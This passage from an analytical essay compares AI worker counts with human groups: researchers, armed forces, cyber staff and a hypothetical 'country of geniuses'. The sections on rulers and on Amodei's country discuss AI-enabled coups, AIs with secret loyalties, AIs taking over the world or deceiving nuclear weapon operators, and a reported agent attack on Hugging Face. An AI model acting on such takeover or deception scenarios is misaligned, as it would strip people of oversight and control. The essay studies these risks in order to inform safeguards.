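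Trammell still considers a technological explosion likely, and he notes that AI researchers might become more intelligent as well as more numerous. But he argues that nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so past data cannot show when an explosion would come. To measure it, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work would indicate the limit.

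### What agent swarms have achieved

In early tests of swarms, large groups of agents that work together on a task, Anthropic ran its Claude Opus 5.5 model in groups of different sizes and found that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. Over two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but Understanding AI reports that the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the larger swarm was mainly faster.

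Naam reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of experiments. He argues that extra agents speed up work on many problems but help much less with harder ones, where he finds that the gains are often logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If ten agents score five points more than one agent, a thousand score 15 points more and a billion only 45. That is a far steeper penalty than Ord's, and Naam considers the gains too weak to sustain a loop in which AI keeps improving itself. He says he has less experimental data than he would like. Some of the flattening may come from the tests, because scores cannot rise above 100%.

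In September 2026, however, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. They also found one task that only a team could finish. Teams helped most on long tasks that let them check their progress as they worked. Much AI research involves tasks like these, so λ for research could be higher than Ord's range.

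OpenAI's mathematics result of the same month is the best-known success for a swarm. The company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as 440 full-time mathematicians work in a year. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so the result is evidence that large numbers of agents can do difficult research.

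But it is much weaker evidence that the work needed so many agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that 10,000 were necessary. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but running thousands of agents is so expensive that the company had not tried. λ was 1, meaning the work divided perfectly, if 1,000 agents would have needed ten times as long (about 37 days), and 0.3 if they would have needed only twice as long (about a week). Brown gave the swarm less than a tenth of the credit and said OpenAI had simply trained a very powerful model.

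Mathematics also suits swarms unusually well, because mathematicians don't have to wait for a training run or a clinical trial. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, nevertheless predicts much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, as AI automates AI research "the way it already has maths". Naam estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Brown, whose view is somewhere between theirs, doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up in AI research any time soon but doesn't rule out a threefold one. With λ at 0.5, tripling the pace would take nine times as many researchers, and with λ at 0.2 it would take 243 times as many.

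### Average researchers and exceptional ones

Human researchers differ enormously in how much they achieve, so the average is a poor basis for comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that in some fields, exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom ten produce 100 units of work each and the other 990 produce one unit each. Together they produce 1,990 units, an average of about two per researcher, although each researcher produces either one unit or 100.

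Adding 1,000 AIs that match the typical researcher would double the laboratory's worker count but add only 1,000 units, raising output by half. A thousand AIs that match one of the best ten would add 100,000 units, 50 times the laboratory's present output. Both figures ignore the parallelisation penalty. The same AI worker count can therefore overstate the AIs' contribution by a factor of two or understate it by a factor of 50, and readers cannot tell which from the human headcount.

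Large numbers may not make up for a lack of exceptional ability. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet, with four strong players suggesting ideas. If progress in AI depends mostly on a few dozen people who choose which experiments are worth running, a million AIs of ordinary ability might add very little. Even a few copies of an AI that chose experiments better than those people would matter a great deal, and a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

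MacAskill and Moorhouse try to address this as *Counting AGIs* does, by counting human equivalents instead of AIs. The count then reflects quality, but someone still has to work out how many human researchers the AIs' contribution is worth, and there is no finite answer for work that no number of ordinary researchers could do.

### Chips for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to think and to test their ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments, rather than of researchers, holds the laboratories back. It quotes a researcher working on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Because AI systems doing research would use chips that could otherwise run experiments, the magazine concludes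 that a laboratory should not use these systems unless their ideas are better than those of its best human researchers.

That conclusion seems too strong. AIs with average ideas could still write code faster or catch a mistake before it ruined an expensive run. Running them may also take little computing power away from experiments. In AI 2027, 6% of the chips run AI researchers and 35% run experiments. A company that moved the 6% to experiments would have 17% more computing power for them. At the rate that the Gemini researcher guessed, that would speed up research by about 12%. Running the AI researchers would therefore be worthwhile if they made the experiments at least 12% more valuable.

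The magazine's argument is more convincing as a limit on how much a huge number of AI researchers could add. If a million researchers share the chips that 1,000 people used before, each can run a thousandth as many experiments. Naam cites consistent data from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. That implies a power-law exponent of about 0.1. However, the data measure growth in tokens rather than researchers, and the extra tokens may have gone into planning better experiments, so the exponent is at most a hint about λ.

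In other sciences, experiments often involve physical equipment, patients or both. A drug trial takes as long as the disease takes to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, but reply that the overall pace is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow ones in medicine. They add that AI researchers could mine existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the experiments that remain. This is a good reply for claims about technology as a whole, but a weaker one for claims about how soon AI will cure a particular disease. For those claims, the right comparison class is the researchers who work on the disease, along with their laboratories.

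### Anthropic's agents

Anthropic's published figures on its own work allow a rough check on these arguments. The company says roughly 30,000 of its agents run at a time. If all of them did research nonstop, at human speed and quality, they would supply as much labour as 131,000 full-time researchers, or 13 times Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 10,000 staff across all the frontier laboratories. Adding them to that staff would make research almost four times as fast with λ at 0.5, and 1.7 times as fast with λ at 0.2. The predicted speed-up for Anthropic alone would be larger, because its own staff is smaller. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

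A steep parallelisation penalty could explain this, as could agents spending much of their time waiting, work that people have to correct, or a shortage of chips for experiments. The published figures do not separate these causes.

A simpler explanation is the share of the work that AI has taken over. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole would take 74% as long as before. Research would then be 35% faster, however many agents did Claude's part. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

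The agents could still be contributing even if the pace is steady. Naam notes that Anthropic says more powerful AI plays a key part in keeping progress at its current rate. If discoveries are getting harder to make, the company may already need much more research labour than it did a year ago just to avoid slowing down.

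## Soldiers, hackers and whole countries

Comparisons with workers and researchers are about how much AI could produce. Comparisons with soldiers, hackers or whole countries are about whether AI systems, or the people who control them, could force others to do what they want. That kind of power depends on how strong the opponent is. If every country doubled its army, none would be stronger relative to the rest, whereas doubling the number of researchers everywhere would lead to more discoveries.

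Numbers are also a poorer guide to power than to output. Around 1900, roughly a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service governed close to 300 million people for the British Empire, or about one official for every 300,000 subjects. They could do this because hundreds of thousands of Indian soldiers, policemen and clerks carried out their orders.

### How many soldiers there are

Most counts of armed forces come from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. Its recent country figures add up to about 20 million people on active duty and 23 million reservists, whom governments can call up in an emergency. The figures also include another 17 million paramilitaries, who belong to armed units outside the regular forces, such as Italy's Carabinieri.

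| Millions of people | Active | Reserve | Paramilitary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.04 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3.05 |
| India | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.62 | 4.25 |
| United States | 1.32 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.11 |
| North Korea | 1.28 | 0.60 | 5.70 | 7.58 |
| Russia | 1.26 | 1.50 | 0.57 | 3.33 |
| Ukraine | 0.68 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Vietnam | 0.45 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 5.49 |
| World | 20 | 23 | 17 | 60 |

The active figures for China, Russia and Ukraine are from the 2026 yearbook, as reported in Censor.NET's *Ukraine ranks among top 10 armies in world in terms of size* (2026). The others are slightly older.

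Many articles give a much smaller world total. 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Country Has the World's Largest Military* (2021) puts it at 27.5 million, using World Bank data. According to Our World in Data, which republishes the World Bank's series, the figures include active personnel and paramilitaries but not reservists, and end in 2020. The World Bank also seems to leave out most of the 8.7 million paramilitaries in the two Koreas, nearly all of whom belong to part-time militias or civil defence units. Without them and the reservists, the IISS figures come to about 28 million, close to the World Bank total.

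The active figure suits claims about a surprise attack, while claims about a long war should include reservists. Paramilitaries matter most for claims about controlling a population, because governments often use them to guard borders and put down unrest. None of these headcounts measures military strength, though. North Korea has the most total personnel of any country, 3.6 times as many as the United States. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would therefore outnumber American forces by more than 100 to one and North Korea's by only 40 to one, but that doesn't make North Korea the harder opponent.

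### How much of an army works at a computer

An infantry company holds a bridge by being there with weapons and stopping anyone else from crossing. An AI instance can't do that, but it could plan the operation, read intercepted messages, schedule fuel deliveries or break into the enemy's radios. It could also fly a drone, but the number of drones limits the number of pilots, so 10,000 instances with 200 drones count as 200 pilots, however skilled they are.

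Armies do a lot of work besides fighting. A commonly quoted figure puts about 26% of a typical country's military personnel in combat roles and the rest in support. For the United States the figure is 17%, or about five people in support for each one in combat. Both numbers are rough, because the 26% has no clear origin and countries define combat differently.

They still allow an estimate of how much of a force software could match. The estimate assumes that software can do none of the combat work and only the support work that people do at a computer. No one has published how much of the support work that is, so the table's middle case uses the 34% of American civilian job tasks that Epoch AI classified as remote.

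| Share of support work done at a computer | US active forces (17% combat) | World active forces (26% combat) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17%, or 220,000 people | 15%, or 3 million |
| 34% | 28%, or 370,000 people | 25%, or 5 million |
| 50% | 42%, or 550,000 people | 37%, or 7.4 million |

On these assumptions, software could match between a sixth and two fifths of an active force. The middle case may be too high, because military support includes a lot of driving, cooking, guarding and repairing vehicles. But some combat roles, such as drone pilot, are already done remotely from an office, and software might do a drone pilot's job before it could do a mechanic's. Armed forces also leave much of their desk work to civilian employees and contractors, who aren't included in these totals.

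Adding more AIs doesn't raise these limits. If the United States had a hundred million instances, they could do the work of its 370,000 military desk staff many times over, but it would still need people or machines to hold the bridge. Better planning and intelligence might let a smaller force hold it, but an AI worker count doesn't show how much smaller.

Autonomous weapons could remove the limit by giving the software a body. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. That would be an army in the ordinary sense, but its size would be the number of drones, and factories build drones and robots far more slowly than a company can start new copies of a model.

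### Why running all night doesn't make more soldiers

The hours factor of 4.38 suits armed forces poorly, because commanders plan around posts held and units ready to fight. With a relief factor of five, software running day and night at a radar station could replace five operators, but the army would still have only one monitored station. A thousand instances could therefore replace about 5,000 operators while holding only 1,000 posts.

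The right number is 5,000 for a claim about how many people the army could release for other duties, and 1,000 for a claim about how much sky the radars cover. The extra hours don't increase the area covered.

The factor would be smaller on campaign anyway. A soldier in a war zone might be on duty for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, or 4,368 hours a year. An instance running continuously works only twice as many. Armies can't keep this up indefinitely, so for each unit they send abroad they commonly keep about two more, one preparing and one recovering. Software needs no recovery, which may be a larger advantage than working through the night.

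The useful share is also harder to define for armed forces. An idle customer-service agent produces nothing, so an economic estimate leaves out its hours. But the crew of a nuclear submarine may spend their whole careers without firing a missile and still do what the government wanted, which was to deter an attack by being ready to fire. If an estimate counted only hours of fighting, most of the world's armed forces would appear almost worthless.

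Some military work does come in queues, and the usual conversion is fine for that work. If analysts have a backlog of a million satellite photographs, software that works all night gets through them sooner. The same is true of translating intercepted messages or checking software for flaws.

### How many people a ruler needs

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. All of these people can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. This may be the most important effect of replacing soldiers, and it may have little to do with how many AIs there are.

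One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and the next official in line carried out the order. The Justice Department had thousands of employees, but Nixon needed only one who was senior enough and willing. The refusals still mattered, because they caused a public outcry that helped end his presidency.

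The right comparison class for this argument is therefore the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. That number can be very small compared with the armed forces. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Three battalions are perhaps 1,500 to 3,000 soldiers, or 0.1 to 0.2% of the American forces on active duty. But those coups worked only because the plotters could stop other units from intervening, so they also depended on far more people standing aside.

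A simple calculation shows why the number needed matters so much. Suppose a plot fails if anybody involved refuses or reports it, and each person has a 5% chance of doing so. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does enough of the work that the plot needs only ten, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or 60%. Replacing 90 people has made success a hundred times more likely, though the same 90 would be invisible in any comparison with an army of a million. (Real people don't decide independently. They watch what others do, so one refusal can lead to many, or fear can keep everyone in line.)

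Software could weaken this check in government offices long before robots weaken it in the army. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch roughly 16 million people. A country the size of the United States would need about 1.9 million to match that ratio. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications and pick out anyone who disagrees with the government. A ruler with such a system might need only a few people to run it, instead of nearly two million informant handlers, letter-openers and clerks who might have doubts.

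That last step depends on the AIs obeying. Forethought expects pressure to make military and government AI follow the law, not just its leaders, and recommends training it to refuse illegal orders. If that worked, the AIs could restore part of the check that human soldiers provided. But it is hard to specify what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and leaders could push for systems that put their orders first.

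A second safeguard is to deliberately keep the number of people needed to use force high. Large groups of autonomous weapons could take orders only when several people had approved them, or each officer could control only a few weapons, so that a general would still have to go through human subordinates. Amodei also worries about too few "fingers on the button". These proposals treat the number of people whose consent a ruler needs as something a government can choose. The danger depends less directly on the number of AIs, since an army of a million drones with one commander threatens a democracy more than an army of two million with a thousand commanders who can each refuse orders.

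Elsewhere in the same report, Forethought estimates that an AI company could run between a million and ten billion human-level copies by 2030. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker, so together they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. Forethought claims that AI could direct more labour towards military research, hacking and strategic planning than the whole world does now, "by orders of magnitude".

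The comparison class there is the roughly 20 million full-time-equivalent workers in research and development of all kinds. The claim is easily true at the top of the range, but the bottom is 5 million AI workers, a quarter of the human total. If a tenth of the world's research were military, the AIs would outnumber those 2 million researchers by 2.5 to one, which is less than even one order of magnitude. The claim then depends on the AIs being more skilled than the humans. Forethought cites a finding that an exceptional worker can be 25 times as productive as the median one, and counting each AI as exceptional would raise the ratio to about 60 to one.

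### Hackers and the people who keep them out

The cyber defenders in Karnofsky's appendix are a better match for AI instances than soldiers are. But there are few reliable counts of cyber staff, whether they attack or defend, and the counts cover very different groups:

| Group | Rough number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Mission Force | 6,000 | Teams that attack foreign networks and defend military ones |
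| North Korea's cyber force | 6,800 | South Korea's official estimate in 2022 |
| Germany's military cyber branch | well over 10,000 | Also the people who run the forces' communications |
| World's security workforce | 5.5 million | ISC2's 2024 estimate, mostly civilians who protect their own employers |

The 5.5 million figure from ISC2, an association of security professionals, includes auditors, managers and people who write policies, so the number who could stop an intruder during an attack must be far smaller. The German military total is also too broad, since dividing an AI population by it would treat people who maintain army radios as hackers.

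Officials already use such ratios to describe threats. In 2023 the director of the FBI told Congress that China's hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to one even if all its cyber staff worked on China. The comparison fails the scope test because the FBI is only a small part of America's defences, which also include the National Security Agency, the military's cyber teams and the security staff of American companies.

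The hours factor works better here than for infantry. Searching software for flaws is a queue of tasks, so an attacker benefits fully from running all night. About 1.3 million instances running continuously would work as many hours as all 5.5 million security staff, and 1,400 would match the hours of the Cyber Mission Force. Defenders who watch a network for intruders are more like the radar station, since each network needs somebody watching at all times and gains little from a second watcher.

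Even when tasks and hours are well matched, a headcount is weak evidence about who would win. METR counted roughly 700 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That is about a ninth the size of the Cyber Mission Force.

One reason is that many attackers searching the same program will find the same flaws. Another is that the number of defended machines can be misleading. If 100,000 military robots run the same software, one flaw might let an attacker take over all of them, whereas the attacker would need ten flaws if the robots ran ten independently written systems. For this sort of reason, Forethought recommends that armed forces buy their AI systems from several suppliers. The number of suppliers may then matter more than the number of people guarding the robots.

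Defenders can also use AI, so the number of human defenders is a poor denominator. Suppose an attacker has 10 million instances, all working at human speed and quality. They equal 43.8 million full-time workers, or eight times the world's security workforce. If the defenders add 2 million instances of their own, worth 8.8 million workers, to that workforce, the ratio falls to about three to one. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI will be able to defend against powerful AI. If he is right, the question is the balance of power between AI systems, and AI attackers are best compared with the defenders' AI rather than with any group of people.

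He is more hopeful about hacking than about biological weapons, partly because he thinks cyber defence has some chance of keeping up with attack if people invest in it. That would depend on who gets the best models first and how quickly they can repair old software. Knowing that there are 5.5 million security staff doesn't help much in predicting either.

### A country of 50 million geniuses

Amodei himself compares AI to a country. He asks readers to imagine one appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million people who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. It takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. He then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about.

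The number, skill and speed in this picture are all assumptions. His definition of powerful AI includes millions of instances, because the hardware that trained the model could run that many, and they absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't derive the 50 million from this. That figure could come from 5 million instances at ten times human speed, which would do as much thinking as 50 million people. But then the 50 million already includes the tenfold time advantage, and mentioning it again counts it twice. If there really are 50 million instances and each is ten times as fast as a person, they do the thinking of 500 million people.

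That could rise to about 2.2 billion if the factor of ten covers only working hours and the instances also run all night. A security adviser might not care whether it was 50 million or 2.2 billion, but anyone who wants to reuse Amodei's country as an AI worker count has to settle the number first.

Amodei writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, yet he gives the country only ten actions for each of ours. He notes elsewhere that powerful AI may have to wait for the physical world or for other software to respond, so the lower figure may allow for those delays.

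Amodei's 50 million geniuses would roughly equal the population of Spain or South Korea, but they would form a larger workforce, because all of them can work while a country's population includes children and pensioners. About 43% of the world's people have jobs, so an ordinary country with 50 million workers would have some 115 million inhabitants. Only about a thousand people have ever won a Nobel Prize, so no nation or profession of 50 million people has comparable skill.

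Amodei wants readers to think of the AIs as a foreign state, not to calculate the ratio of 50 million to another population. The five dangers he lists suggest why a state served him better than an army. The country might be hostile, terrorists might hire some of its people, or a dictator might own all of it. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment, or it might change the world so fast that everything became unstable. An army would have fitted the first and third dangers, but armies don't usually cause mass unemployment.

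A country also does several things at once. Amodei's geniuses could divide their efforts among software, hacking, research on physical technology, relationship building and statecraft. Military planners assess foreign states by both what they can do and what they want. Amodei thinks his country of geniuses would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, so he puts most weight on what it would want.

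The number matters surprisingly little to this argument. If the country had 5 million geniuses instead of 50 million, the security adviser would presumably be almost as alarmed. Skill, speed and the possibility that they all want the same thing do most of the work. An ordinary nation of 50 million has parties, factions and families that pull in different directions. Copies of one model might not. Forethought points out that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few systems, so if those had a secret loyalty to one person, all of the copies could share it. For judging power, such a population may be closer to one will with 50 million pairs of hands than to a nation. (Amodei himself warns that the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien, so he doesn't assume that they are united.)

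### Territory, industry and bodies

The comparison is weakest on physical capacity. A country in a datacentre has none of the land, farms, power stations, factories or people who can carry rifles that a real country has. It runs in buildings that belong to somebody else and needs people to repair its cooling system. The state that hosts it could also cut off its electricity, which makes it much less of a military threat than a real country.

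Amodei calls the AIs' lack of a body the best possible counterargument and gives two replies. First, the AIs could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up research on robots or build a fleet of them. Second, physical presence may not be necessary, since people already do a lot on behalf of people they have never met.

The second reply is better, at least for the early stages. A company director can have a factory built on another continent by sending emails and money, and so could an AI. The Indian Civil Service worked this way on a larger scale, with its thousand officials ruling mostly through other people. But this control lasts only while those people cooperate. If they learn that AIs are giving the orders, they may stop, and the AIs would then need force of their own.

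Seizing machines is a weaker answer. Self-driving cars could block roads and injure people, but they can't dig coal or replace a burnt-out transformer. A fleet of robots would do more, but somebody would have to build it first, in factories that humans would presumably still be guarding. How long the building takes matters a lot, and 50 million geniuses could shorten the design work far more than the construction.

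The objection is much weaker if a state controls the datacentre, because the state already has land, factories and soldiers, and the AIs add planning, research and hacking. Amodei writes that if one country's military owned all the geniuses and other countries had nothing comparable, the result would resemble a war between humans and mice. He is less worried about AI companies acting alone, because they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". His country of geniuses is therefore a better comparison for AI that a government controls than for AI acting by itself.

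Nuclear weapons could still deter such a state, but Amodei isn't sure, because powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He admits these may not be feasible. If they aren't, a country with a few hundred working warheads could resist 50 million geniuses, or 500 million, with fewer people than a large technology company employs.

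## The same AI populations against every group

Amodei picked 50 million for a thought experiment. Epoch AI's two counts are better suited to a full calculation because they come from data on chips and usage. They are 7 million digital workers at OpenAI in 2025 and 33 to 171 million agents on the chips shipped through 2027.

The 7 million are equivalent to about 10 million full-time workers, and the agents are equivalent to between 145 million and 749 million, with nothing subtracted for idle time or poor work.

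The table shows the ratio of each AI population to each of six human groups, before and after the conversion. The high total for knowledge workers comes from Forrester and the low one from McKinsey. Researchers are counted in full-time equivalents. A dagger marks ratios whose units don't match.

| Human group | People | 7 million digital workers | As 10 million full-time workers | 33 million agents | As 145 million full-time workers | 171 million agents | As 749 million full-time workers |
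|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World employment | 3.6 billion | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.9%† | 4% | 4.8%† | 21% |
| Knowledge workers, high | 1.25 billion | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.6%† | 12% | 14%† | 60% |
| Knowledge workers, low | 230 million | 3% | 4.4% | 14%† | 63% | 74%† | 3.3 times |
| Armed forces on active duty | 20 million | 35%† | 51%† | 1.7 times† | 7.2 times† | 8.6 times† | 37 times† |
| Researchers | 11 million | 64% | 93% | 3 times† | 13 times | 16 times† | 68 times |
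| Frontier laboratory staff | 10,000 | 700 times | 1,000 times | 3,300 times† | 14,500 times | 17,100 times† | 75,000 times |

Sixteen of the 36 ratios have a dagger. Ten of them divide the number of agents that run all year by the number of people who work less than a quarter of the year. The other six are the whole armed forces row, which has daggers because neither instances nor working hours measure posts held.

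The remaining ratios can make the same AI population look negligible or enormous, depending on the human group chosen. Ten million AI workers are 0.3% of the world's workforce, nearly as many as all its researchers, and a thousand times the staff of the frontier laboratories. The hours conversion turns a human majority into an AI majority in only one case, where 171 million agents go from 74% of the low knowledge-worker total to 3.3 times that total.

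The 7 million and 171 million in the table are calculated differently, so the gap between them does not measure growth. The 7 million figure covers one company in 2025 and is based only on the chips that served its customers, while the agent count is based on every chip that manufacturers ship over three years. The 7 million figure also accounts for how fast models produce text, which the agents' hours leave out.

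The difference in speed may be large. OpenAI served its users with about 480,000 H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's estimate implies nearly 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 could have supplied 255 to 340 million full-time workers if all of them had run models. That is well above 145 million, the low end for a much larger stock of chips. Either an agent does as much work in an hour as several people, at least when measured in tokens, or the earlier estimate was too generous.

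### What drives the result

| What varies | Lowest value | Highest value | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human group | 10,000 laboratory staff | 3.6 billion workers | 360,000-fold |
| 90% interval on the 7 million | 400,000 | 300 million | 750-fold |
| Model that the agents run on | 33 million frontier agents | 1.9 billion efficient agents | 58-fold |
| Definition of a knowledge worker | 230 million | 1.25 billion | 5.4-fold |
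| Number of frontier agents | 33 million | 171 million | 5.2-fold |
| Hours factor | 1 | 4.38 | 4.4-fold |

The choice of human group has by far the largest effect, spanning about five and a half powers of ten. The interval on the 7 million spans just under three, and the hours factor spans less than one.

However, the 360,000-fold range comes from choosing different human groups, while the 750-fold interval reflects uncertainty about a single number. Most of the 360,000-fold range disappears once the claim is specified. For a claim about the whole economy, the number of workers is unlikely to be far wrong. The number of knowledge workers is uncertain by about fivefold, and the number of AI researchers by perhaps tenfold. Once the group is chosen, the AI count is usually the least certain number in the comparison, so more work on the human total won't help much.

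That weakness matters more for some groups than for others. At the bottom of the interval, OpenAI's AIs would supply the labour of about 580,000 full-time workers, still 58 times the laboratories' staff. At the top, they would supply the labour of 440 million, still only 12% of world employment. Across the whole interval, then, the AIs outnumber the laboratories' staff but not the world's workers. But they could equal anywhere from 5% of the number of researchers to 40 times that number, so the interval doesn't show which of those two groups is larger.

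Some estimates instead divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI tries this for OpenAI as a comparison, and the result is near the bottom of that interval. OpenAI's hardware can do 10^25 operations a day, and a brain perhaps 10^15 a second, which gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

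The units don't match either. The 100,000 brains run day and night, so they do the work of 300,000 people on eight-hour days, and the two methods' results differ by a factor of about 23. Even on this low estimate, OpenAI's AIs would do the work of about 440,000 full-time employees, or 44 times the laboratories' staff.

### Turning the choice into years

Because AI capacity is growing quickly, the choice of group also decides when AIs appear to overtake people. The delay between passing one group and passing a larger one is:

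years = ln(larger group / smaller group) / ln(yearly growth factor)

World employment is about 330 times the number of researchers. An AI population growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the world's AI computing capacity, would therefore pass world employment 4.9 years after passing the number of researchers. Li finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which would cut the delay to 3.8 years. Using UNESCO's count of 8.9 million researchers in 2018 would make the gap 400-fold and the delays 5.0 and 3.9 years. Two forecasters using the same AI population could therefore give dates four or five years apart for AI overtaking humans, because one meant researchers and the other meant everyone with a job.

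Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year that ordinary computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The rates differ because running agents also depends on how much memory the chips have and how fast they exchange data, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips do especially well on this kind of work. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's agent capacity by mid-2026 but only half of its peak computing power. The article gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity.

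Growth of 4.6-fold a year is probably too high for a forecast of several years. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and a total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. If the total grew from 1 in mid-2025 to 4.6 in mid-2026, that year added 3.6. If additions keep growing 3.3-fold a year, the next year adds 11.9 and brings the total to 16.5, which is growth of 3.6-fold. The year after that, the total grows 3.4-fold.

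The next generation of chips should also bring a smaller improvement. In Epoch AI's model, agent capacity per chip rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300 and should rise about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Nvidia's upcoming VR200.

Growth in total computing power is slowing too. Epoch AI reports that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. Broadcom is an exception to the slowdown, as the computing power of the chips it ships for Google doubled in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

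AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. At that rate, AI workers would outnumber all human workers about seven years after outnumbering the researchers.

The next table starts from OpenAI's 10 million full-time workers in September 2025 and gives the date at which they would pass each group.

| Human group | 4.6-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
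|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 11 million | late 2025 | late 2025 | late 2025 |
| Knowledge workers, 230 million | autumn 2027 | spring 2028 | early 2029 |
| Knowledge workers, 1.25 billion | late 2028 | autumn 2029 | end of 2030 |
| World employment, 3.6 billion | mid-2029 | summer 2030 | early 2032 |

Changing the definition of "knowledge worker" moves the crossing date by one to two years, about as much as the choice between the fastest and slowest growth rates. If AI populations grow 3.3-fold a year, using a human group ten times too small brings the crossing forward by almost two years, and leaving out the hours factor for running agents pushes it back by 15 months.

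Li and Bye's agent counts give similar dates. If the chips shipped through 2027 supply 145 to 749 million full-time workers at the end of that year, and capacity then grows 3.3-fold a year, the agents start to outnumber the world's employed people between spring 2029 and autumn 2030. The dates agree partly by luck, since one calculation covers a single company and the other covers all the world's chips.

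All these dates assume steady growth, which would become very expensive. Five years at 3.3-fold a year multiplies capacity by almost 400. Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even if the computing power a dollar buys doubled every year, yearly spending would have to grow about twelvefold over those five years, to roughly a tenth of today's world output. Better software could reduce spending by getting more work out of each chip, but the hardware growth rates don't include software improvements.

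The dates also don't measure ability. If we run the 3.3-fold trend backwards from 10 million, OpenAI's AIs equalled 10,000 laboratory staff in number in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. No AI system could do those people's jobs then, however many copies the chips might have run. A crossing date in 2030 could be just as meaningless for any work that AI still can't do.

### One row with the discounts

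The ratio of 13 to 68 full-time AI workers for each human researcher assumes that every agent in the world does research and never waits. Suppose instead that 10% of the agents are free for research and that 30% of their hours are useful.

| Step | 33 million agents per 11 million researchers | 171 million agents per 11 million researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents divided by researchers | 3.0 | 16 |
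| After the hours factor of 4.38 | 13 | 68 |
| After a 10% allocation share | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| After a 30% useful share | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The two discounts reduce the ratio of AI to human labour 33-fold, far more than the hours factor raised it. At the low end, AI labour falls from 13 times the human total to less than half of it. If AI labour overtakes human labour, the discounts would delay that by about three years at 3.3-fold growth a year.

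Their effect on the pace of research is smaller because of the parallelisation penalty. With λ at 0.5, adding the undiscounted AI labour to the human researchers would make research 3.8 to 8.3 times as fast, while adding the discounted labour would make it 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. The discounted figure is still a large gain for science as a whole, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

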